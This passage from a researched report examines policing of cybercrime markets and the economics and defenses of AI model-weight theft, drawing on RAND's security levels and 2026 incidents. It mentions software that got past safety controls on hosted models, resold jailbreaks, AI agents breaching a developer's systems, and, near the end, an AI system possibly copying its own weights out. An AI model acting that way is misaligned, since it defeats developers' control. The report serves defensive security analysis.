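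However, the sites that came back after the first wave drew 80 to 90% fewer visits than the originals had. Total attacks still recovered within about six weeks, presumably because newer booters and other attack methods replaced the seized sites. The seizures therefore hurt the targeted businesses far more than the overall trade, and an operator's quick return is a poor measure of the damage to either.

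Police also tried to reduce demand. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google advertisements warning people in the UK searching for booters that such attacks are illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing during the campaign, while attacks on American ones kept rising. According to Vu and colleagues, the advertisements cost only a few thousand pounds, but the effect faded soon after they stopped, and similar campaigns elsewhere in Europe had mixed results.

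Payment companies have had some success too. When PayPal closed accounts linked to booters, only 11% of the PayPal customers of vDOS, a large booter, switched to Bitcoin, according to research that Collier and colleagues cite. Even so, vDOS probably stayed profitable until police arrested its operators.

*FBI Seizes NightmareStresser DDoS-for-Hire Domains in Operation PowerOFF* (Waqas, 2026) reports that American and Canadian police seized the web addresses of another booter in September 2026, after linking it to hundreds of thousands of attacks and attempted attacks.

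### From RaidForums to BreachForums

RaidForums, an English-language forum for stolen data, went offline in early 2022, and American officials announced its seizure that April. By then a former member had opened BreachForums as a replacement. The FBI arrested him in March 2023, and his deputy closed the site for fear that police had access to it. It reopened in June. The FBI seized that version in May 2024, but it was running again within about two weeks. French police arrested several suspected administrators in 2025, and police seized another BreachForums address that October. A forum with that name was still running in 2026.

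In the latest setback for BreachForums, Have I Been Pwned's *BreachForums (2026) Data Breach* reports that a rival forum published the site's data in December 2026, including private messages and 711,000 email addresses. Some of the addresses belonged to members and others to people whose stolen data appeared in posts. Fadilpašić (2026), in *BreachForums cybercrime site hacked, attackers leak 711,000 email addresses*, identifies the rival as Breached and says the two forums were competing for prestige.

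The timing of the theft shows why each revival is risky for members. Paganini (2026), in *BreachForums leak was copied on handover day in August*, relays a finding that somebody copied the data on 11 August, as a new administrator took over, rather than in a November break-in. Members had trusted the old administrator with their private messages, and then had to trust the new one and anybody else with access during the handover. They could not know whether police were among those people, as police had been at Hansa.

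BreachForums is good evidence that a forum's name and community can survive repeated arrests. The trade there may still have shrunk, because a forum can reopen with fewer serious sellers, as the booters reopened with fewer visitors. Anyone who traded AI logins or stolen code there could also have moved to Telegram without leaving a public trace.

Police can do more damage by arresting the person who holds the money. SC Media's *Major Russian-language cybercrime forum XSS.is shut down, alleged admin arrested* (2026) reports the arrest in Kyiv of a man who allegedly earned more than €7 million as a trusted escrow service on XSS.is, a forum with over 50,000 members. The forum has since returned, but users trust it less. A new escrow service may need years to earn enough trust to handle large deals, far longer than the day it can take to copy the old site's layout.

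### How police attacked LockBit's reputation

LockBit was the most active ransomware service when police from ten countries took over its website in February 2024. They seized its servers but kept the site online, with the design LockBit had used to threaten victims. The police replaced the countdowns to the release of stolen files with countdowns to disclosures about LockBit itself. Affiliates who logged in found a message saying that police had their details.

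The police also reported finding data from victims who had already paid LockBit to delete it. This made LockBit's promise to delete data less believable, and its income depended on that promise. In the earlier example, a company facing a certain loss of $2 million would pay at most $400,000 if it saw a 20% chance that the thieves would keep their word. If that chance fell to 5%, it would pay at most $100,000. In May 2024 the United States, Britain and Australia named LockBit's alleged leader and imposed sanctions on him, which also gave victims a legal reason not to pay.

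LockBit was back online within a week of the February operation. But in May the National Crime Agency said that the number of active affiliates had fallen from 194 to 69 and that LockBit's monthly attacks in Britain had dropped by 73%. The agency was assessing its own operation, and affiliates who left could take their skills to a rival gang. The figures are fairly good evidence that the operation damaged LockBit, but weak evidence that ransomware fell overall.

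This method works by damaging reputations, so it would do little against WormGPT, a name that any seller can use. It would do more against a reseller that has supplied working AI accounts for a year, or against the guarantor on a large forum.

### Microsoft's case and the providers' bans

AI companies can act without waiting for the police. The best-documented case is Microsoft's lawsuit against a group it calls Storm-2139. Teiss' *Microsoft sues cybercriminals for breaching Azure OpenAI platform* reports that the company filed it in Virginia in December 2024 against ten unidentified people. Microsoft accused them of collecting customers' login details from public websites, using custom software to get past the safety controls on its hosted OpenAI models, and selling access.

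The lawsuit helped Microsoft identify the people behind some of the accounts. Microsoft's proposed *Amended Complaint* names four people and leaves seven unidentified. According to the complaint, the group's products included sexual images of celebrities made without their consent. A court had let Microsoft seize a website central to the operation. In February 2025, the company said the seizure had turned suspected members against one another and that some had written to its lawyers to blame others. That resembles the mistrust police hoped to create at Hansa and LockBit, but it does not show how many customers stopped making such images or how many found another seller.

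Account bans are much more common than lawsuits. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024 for breaking its rules. Such totals don't measure how many networks came back, and sellers who offer free replacement logins clearly expect bans. The outages at the reseller Jet Night are the clearest sign in 2026 that action against resellers had an effect, though the victims of the thefts, rather than the AI companies, probably caused them. Nobody appears to have published a before-and-after study of AI resellers like the ones on booters.

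Bans differ from police seizures because a company can repeat them every day at little cost. Suppose a stolen account works for ten days, and the reseller then needs a day to replace it. Customers are without access about 9% of the time, month after month. A single 19-hour seizure cuts off access for less than 3% of one month. Repeated bans also use up the reseller's supply of accounts, whereas a booter that loses its web address usually keeps the machines it attacks with.

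AI companies could measure displacement better than the police can. Many resellers add the same hidden instructions to every customer's request. After banning a group of accounts, a company could search for those instructions in requests from other accounts over the following weeks. If 70% of the requests returned through other accounts, the ban would have removed 30% of that reseller's use of the model, at least for a time. The company would miss anyone who moved to a competitor's model, so several companies would have to compare records to find the true figure.

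Changes to the models can be more effective than bans. OpenAI closed three of the services covered in *Malla* just by retiring old models. But fixes that make jailbreaks stop working sooner have also pushed some forum members towards downloaded models. This displacement from one product to another would not show up in a count of sales on a single forum.

### What each good leaves open to attack

| | What the AI company can stop | What police or courts can pursue | What remains |
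|---|---|---|---|
| **Jailbreak of a hosted model** | The method, once noticed | Sellers and their websites | The skill to find another |
| **Uncensored model** | Future releases of its own open models | Paid services that run the model | Every downloaded copy |
| **Resold access** | Keys and accounts | Account thieves, resellers, hosts and payment accounts | Demand for cheap or anonymous access |
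| **Stolen weights** | Nothing, once the file has left | The thief, brokers, known buyers and hosts | Every copy that police do not find |

The booter studies apply best to resold AI access. Both trades rent out a service by the month to customers who mostly lack technical skill, and both depend on wholesalers. In visit records from seized booters, the ten largest suppliers received 97% of the automated requests, some of which came from smaller services reselling their capacity. Several small booters vanished when Webstresser closed, apparently because it had been carrying out their attacks. A wholesaler that supplies several AI resellers would be a similarly good target for police, though the number of attacks recovered about three weeks after Webstresser closed.

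Warning advertisements might also work on people who buy stolen logins. Collier and colleagues think the British campaign succeeded because many customers believed booters were more or less legal. Someone looking for a cheap coding assistant may believe the same about a shared account. Such a campaign would have little effect where local authorities tolerate the trade, as they appear to with the resellers in Beijing.

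All of these services use hosts, which police can also target. *FBI seizes ‘bulletproof’ hosting site accused of facilitating child abuse, money laundering* (Martin, 2026) reports that the FBI seized the web address of Virtualine in October 2026. Virtualine rented out servers, promised to disregard complaints, and boasted on Hack Forums about ignoring them. Losing a host could interrupt a criminal chatbot or a reseller's website, but the operator can rent from another host, and the loss would not affect a model on a customer's own computer.

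The findings on drug markets are harder to apply to AI. Closing a market should do more harm to sellers of jailbreaks or stolen logins than to drug dealers, who still have the drugs and can sell them two months later. By then, the AI seller's whole stock may have expired. But drug dealers have to send parcels, which gives police addresses to collect, while AI sellers deliver a few lines of text. Although prices did not rise after Onymous, this is weak evidence about AI accounts, whose prices depend on how quickly the companies close them. The effect of police secretly running a market probably carries over to any forum, since it depends on members' fear of exposure rather than on what they sell.

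These studies apply least well to stolen weights. Drugs and booter services have many suppliers, so customers of a closed site can go elsewhere. If a thief has the only stolen copy of a model, an arrest before the first sale leaves buyers with no other supplier, so d in the formula is close to zero. An arrest after a sale may punish the thief without removing the buyer's copy, and if a copy is already circulating for free, there may be no seller to arrest.

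A delay of a few weeks could still matter. In the earlier example, a stolen model was worth $4.5 million to a buyer on the first day and lost its advantage over nine months. If the arrest of a broker delayed the sale by six weeks, the file would be worth about $3.1 million, almost a third less. A drug dealer delayed by six weeks would lose some sales, but the drugs would keep their value. Police could cause such a delay only if they knew about the theft, though, and a copy can stay hidden for months. Somebody took the BreachForums data in August, and it did not become public until December.

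## What this means for protecting model weights

Arresting someone who steals model weights does not remove the copies already made, so developers have to deter the theft or block it. Research on illegal markets helps with deterrence, because people who steal to sell will weigh what they can earn against what they risk.

### The thief's sum

The expected profit of such a thief is

pV − c − qF

Here p is the chance that the theft succeeds, V is the sale price and c is the cost of the attack. The last term is q, the chance that police catch the thief, times F, the cost of the punishment in money. An attack with a 5% chance of success, a price of $100,000 and a cost of $50,000 brings in $5,000 on average, so the thief loses an average of $45,000 before any punishment. Breaking even, still before any punishment, would take a price of $1 million or a 50% chance of success.

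Weights could well sell for more than $100,000. If a stolen model is worth $4.5 million to a buyer on the first day, as in the earlier example, the same attack is worth $225,000 to a thief with a buyer waiting. If the thief has only a one in five chance of finding a buyer at that price, the attack is worth $45,000 and loses money again. Much of the deterrence therefore comes from how hard it is to find and convince a buyer, and it would weaken if an established broker began to deal in weights.

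Thieves can also demand money from the company. If it would pay $3 million to stop a leak, the attack is worth $150,000 even when nobody else wants the file.

An employee with access to the weights spends almost nothing on the attack and is much more likely to succeed than an outsider. With a 50% chance of success and a price of $1 million, the theft has an expected value of $500,000. If the chance of arrest is 20%, punishment deters the employee only if they consider prison and a lost career worse than losing $2.5 million. Employees may not make this calculation, though. Peter Williams sold his employer's hacking tools even though he earned more from his job than from the broker.

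A state that wants to use the model itself doesn't need a buyer. If it values the weights at $1 billion, a 5% chance of getting them is worth $50 million to it. Weak resale markets therefore deter outsiders who need the money, but they deter insiders less and don't deter these states.

### Five kinds of attacker

The usual way to describe these differences comes from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), based on interviews with 32 experts from governments, AI companies and the security industry. It sorts attackers into five classes, OC1 to OC5 (for "operational capacity"), and defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop the class with the same number.

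| Class | Typical attacker | People and time | Budget, up to | Sale price needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OC1** | Hobbyist | One person, several days | $1,000 | $10,000 |
| **OC2** | Professional hacker working alone | One person, several weeks | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| **OC3** | Crime syndicate, or an insider | Ten people, several months | $1 million | $10 million |
| **OC4** | State hacking group | 100 people, one year | $10 million | $100 million |
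| **OC5** | Top priority of a leading state | 1,000 people, several years | $1 billion | $10 billion |

The sale prices in the last column are not RAND's. They assume that the attacker spends the whole budget and has a 10% chance of both stealing and selling the file.

No known sale of stolen software comes near $10 million. Williams was promised a little over $4 million across eight contracts, so a syndicate that spent its full budget on stealing weights for resale would probably lose money. The budgets are upper limits, though, and RAND notes that well-equipped attackers reuse tools they already have, so an additional attack costs less than it appears to. Insiders are in the same class as syndicates but have far smaller budgets, because their access replaces most of what an outsider would have to pay for.

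Each security level includes everything in the levels below it. SL1 is ordinary good practice, such as prompt software updates and two-factor authentication. At SL2 the company keeps weights only on servers, tracks every copy and pays outsiders to test its defences. SL3 adds an insider threat programme and software that lets staff use a model without being able to copy it. SL4 isolates the stored weights and uses hardware to limit how fast data can leave. At SL5, copies that are not serving customers sit on a network with no outside connection. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that it would probably take help from national security agencies.

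The higher levels also require more independent layers of defence, with two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If an attacker has a 30% chance of getting through each layer, the chance of getting through two is 9%, and through four about 0.8%. For the state that values the weights at $1 billion, the expected value of an attempt falls from $90 million with two layers to about $8 million with four, which is less than the $10 million budget of an OC4 operation. Good enough security can therefore make an attack not worth its cost even to a state, which a low resale price cannot do. But the chances multiply like this only if the layers fail independently, and they may not if one administrator controls all four.

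RAND also listed 38 ways to steal weights, from tricking an employee to an armed break-in, and stressed that strong defenses against one kind of attack do not make up for weak defenses against another. If somebody can bribe an engineer for $200,000, a network that would cost $10 million to break into gives little protection.

These levels are based on judgment rather than tests. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but some thought SL3 would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

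### How well the leading developers protect their weights

In its May 2025 policy, Anthropic set a security standard, ASL-3, that requires weights to be "highly protected against non-state attackers". This is close to the aim of SL3. The company had also promised to pause development if a model became more dangerous than its protections allowed.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, Anthropic now considers some of the old commitments sensible only if its competitors match them, because it might otherwise fall behind less careful companies. Anthropic (2026) described the change as reinforcing what had worked and improving the rest. It also cited RAND's finding about state attackers and concluded that the company might be unable to meet the higher standards alone.

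Anthropic's new Responsible Scaling Policy separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, ASL-3 protections should continue to apply to all of Anthropic's models, while the recommendations for the industry name SL4 and cover threats from insiders, including the chief executive. Mowshowitz objects that a company should try very hard to do whatever it thinks everyone should be required to do.

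A company has an economic reason to stop short of that. Suppose a theft would cost the developer $100 million and other people $900 million. A measure that lowers the chance of theft by one percentage point is worth $1 million to the developer and $10 million to society as a whole. If the measure costs $5 million, a developer that considers only its own losses will reject it, even though society would gain from it. *Securing AI from exfiltration*, an article in the newsletter multipliercg, describes company security teams as trying to improve protection without slowing development. It also mentions the SL5 Task Force, a group building prototypes of the highest security level for companies to adopt.

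Outside assessments put the leading companies at about the middle of the scale. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below level three. *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the same rating, while *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) puts both below level three.

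A company at security level three (SL3) should be able to keep out criminal gangs, but one just below it may not. The weak resale market makes this somewhat less worrying, because gangs have the least to gain of the possible thieves. It is less reassuring about insiders, whom SL3 is also meant to stop.

### Three incidents in 2026

None of the three best-known security incidents at these companies in 2026 appears to have reached the weights.

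In April, a private group got in through a supplier and used Claude Mythos Preview without permission. The group did not steal the model itself, as techyes' *Anthropic claude mythos breach humiliation* (2026) notes. Anthropic had limited the model to about 40 companies, but information from the Mercor breach helped the group guess where to find it, Fortune reported. A stolen archive can therefore help an intruder even when it has no proven market value. Bloomberg saw screenshots and a live demonstration, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), and the group reportedly still had access when the story appeared about two weeks later. The Next Web attributed the lapse to a gap between Anthropic's own controls and those around its suppliers.

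In October, a security startup called Cathedral disclosed that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. Cathedral was working within a programme that invites outsiders to look for flaws. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the agents got in through other companies' software for sales, personnel and IT, and reached salary details, meeting transcripts and messages about advanced models. Anthropic said the agents had not reached weights, source code or customers' conversations.

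The 12 hours make the break-in sound easier than it was. According to Tangermann (2026), in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*, Anthropic told reporters that Cathedral had first spent days attacking Anthropic's own software without success. Anthropic also accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger and not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral replied that it had looked at as little data as possible. Both companies have something to sell or defend, but 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026) also quotes Alex Stamos, the security chief of another AI company, who read the draft findings. He thought the problem was real and hard, and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

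The OpenAI case involved an insider. On 30 September the company found a recording device plugged into the back of a conference room television. According to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), OpenAI used its own models to help trace the device to an engineer, and installed a camera that filmed the engineer checking behind the television. The FBI arrested the engineer on 9 October. OpenAI said it had no indication that the engineer had wrongly accessed or removed weights, source code or customer data.

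A microphone could pick up who has access to a 1,000-gigabyte file and how the company guards it, though it could not copy the file itself. The complaint does not state what the recordings were for, so the case does not show whether anyone was planning a sale.

All three incidents came to light within weeks. Several of RAND's experts said that most of the well-funded state attacks they knew about had never become public, so this list may leave out the most serious attempts.

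### Fewer people and slower copying

Past cases are good evidence for reducing the number of people who can copy the weights. Williams had unusually wide access to his employer's network, and an employee of an early customer leaked Mistral's model. If each person with access has a one in 1,000 chance of stealing the file in a given year, a company has a 63% chance of at least one theft that year if 1,000 people have access and a 3% chance if 30 do.

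Restricting access slows research, because engineers must ask for things they used to do themselves. RAND's experts argued about this more than most measures. Some thought weights could not be safe unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, and others thought such a cut unnecessary or impossible. Software that lets people run or retrain a model without seeing the file would ease the conflict between security and research speed. The main weakness of restricting access is that a determined buyer can concentrate on the few people who still have it. If bribes and threats raise each person's chance of stealing the weights tenfold, the company with 30 people faces a 26% chance of theft.

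Because weight files are large, a limit on outgoing data can make copying one take longer than the file keeps its value. At 100 megabytes a second, a thief could copy 1,000 gigabytes in under three hours. A server that only answers questions needs much less bandwidth. If it produces 5,000 tokens a second, at about four bytes each, it sends out 20 kilobytes a second, and a copy limited to that rate would take 19 months. By Positive Technologies' estimate, free models would match the stolen one on hacking tasks after 5 to 13 months, before the thief had finished.

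This also helps to explain why experts disagreed about the limit. Some called it extremely useful, while others called it ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. It works well against a thief who controls one server, but a thief who controls 200 and takes a different part of the file from each would need about three days, or less with a compressed copy. The limit also hinders staff who need to move weights between data centres, and it doesn't stop anyone from carrying weights out on a portable drive, which is how Williams removed his employer's tools. SL4 therefore bans devices near the machines that store weights.

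Slower copying gives defenders more time to stop a theft before it finishes. Anthropic's monitoring noticed some of Cathedral's activity before the startup reported it, and the company cut off access the same day. If a security team reacts after 24 hours, a thief who needs three days to copy the file has only a third of it, which is of little use alone, while a thief copying at 100 megabytes a second finished 21 hours earlier.

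Fast response is expensive because skilled people must be on duty at all hours and will sometimes shut down working systems over a false alarm. It also works only if someone notices the intruder. The same company that stopped Cathedral within a day had apparently not stopped the Mythos group when Bloomberg published its story.

### Suppliers and colleagues

The Mythos and Cathedral incidents both involved weak suppliers, and TeamPCP got into companies through free software that had been tampered with. Checking every supplier takes time and delays useful purchases. Repairs can also be disruptive. Anthropic, for example, switched off the affected business tools until their makers confirmed a fix.

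Checks on suppliers also miss things, because customers rarely get to examine a supplier's systems. If a company has 50 suppliers and each has a 2% chance of a serious breach in a year, the chance of at least one breach is 64%. Halving each supplier's risk would only lower that to 39%. A company can protect its weights better by assuming that some supplier will be breached and keeping outside software off the machines that hold the weights. So far, intruders who breached suppliers have obtained business records and use of a model, but not its weights, so the evidence for this measure is stronger for stolen access than for stolen weights.

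Colleagues may notice things that monitoring software misses. RAND's SL3 includes a programme for reporting security risks, and its SL4 includes occasional tests of employees' integrity. Employees need a way to report risks without going through their managers, since Williams's employer put him in charge of investigating his own leak.

Rewards would make reporting more likely, particularly when many people know about a theft. If a rival developer bought stolen weights and 24 of its employees knew, a 5% chance of each one reporting it would mean a 71% chance that at least one did. That risk would deter many companies, but it would hardly deter an intelligence agency whose staff are used to keeping secrets, or an insider who tells nobody.

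The main drawback is that innocent people come under suspicion. Suppose a company has 2,000 employees, two of them thieves, and a programme that flags 90% of thieves and 1% of everybody else. It would flag about 20 innocent people and probably both thieves, so only about one in 12 flagged employees would be guilty. If the company treats each flag as an accusation, staff will soon stop reporting anything.

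### Recognising a stolen copy

A developer can hide a *fingerprint* in a model, such as an unusual answer to an unusual question, and later use it to recognise a stolen copy. Putting a different fingerprint in each internal copy would also show which copy leaked. Mistral's leaked model had a mark of this kind.

Fingerprints mainly deter buyers who have something to lose. A rival developer might expect to gain $5 million from a stolen model, but a 30% chance of being caught and paying $20 million in penalties would cost it $6 million on average. Fingerprints are less useful against an agency or gang that runs the model in private, because nobody who could check for the fingerprint sees the model's answers. Further training may also remove the fingerprint. Adding one takes little work, but the original developer has to check that it does not harm the model's answers and keep a record of every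 copy.

A fingerprint that anyone could check would let sellers of stolen weights prove that a file is genuine, which they otherwise have great trouble doing. The developer should therefore keep the test secret and avoid publicly confirming that a sample is real, at least while the thief is still looking for a buyer.

Decoys increase buyers' doubts. RAND recommends *honeypots*, false targets that raise an alarm when an intruder touches them. A convincing fake weights file would work as a honeypot, and if buyers believed that half the files for sale were fake, they would offer half as much. Decoys take work to keep believable, and an insider may know which file is real.

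Watching forums is among the cheapest measures, since a few analysts or a subscription to a security company's service can cover the main sites. It would have turned up the offers of code from Mistral and GitHub, but it would have missed all of Williams's sales. It also turns up many false claims that somebody has to investigate. It is more useful for spotting things thieves could use to break in, such as stolen logins, than for spotting stolen weights, because a developer can cancel its employees' logins before anybody uses them but can't undo the theft of weights already on sale. The Electronic Arts theft reportedly began with a cheap stolen login.

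### Thieves who never sell

Research on underground markets is largely irrelevant to the choice between the upper security levels, because the most dangerous thieves are states that don't intend to sell the weights. RAND estimates that each of the leading cyber powers can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. If one a year targets a given developer, the earlier figures imply a 25% chance of theft within three years with two layers of defence, and about 2% with four. Those chances don't depend on the price the weights would fetch on a forum.

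A thief's calculation of profit doesn't explain leaks made for attention or on principle either. Nobody is known to have paid for NovelAI's files, LLaMA or the Mistral model, and all three spread anyway. The newsletter multipliercg also raises the possibility of an AI system copying its own weights out of the company, and such a system would not be trying to sell them.

States do buy, however, as Operation Zero's customers show, and they can also buy directly from an employee they recruit, without a broker. Because a stranger selling a single file is hard to trust, a state will probably prefer an employee who can copy each new model as it appears. The state will then have to keep in touch with that employee for months or years, which gives investigators more chances to notice than a single sale would. Removing that one person's access can also prevent several later thefts.
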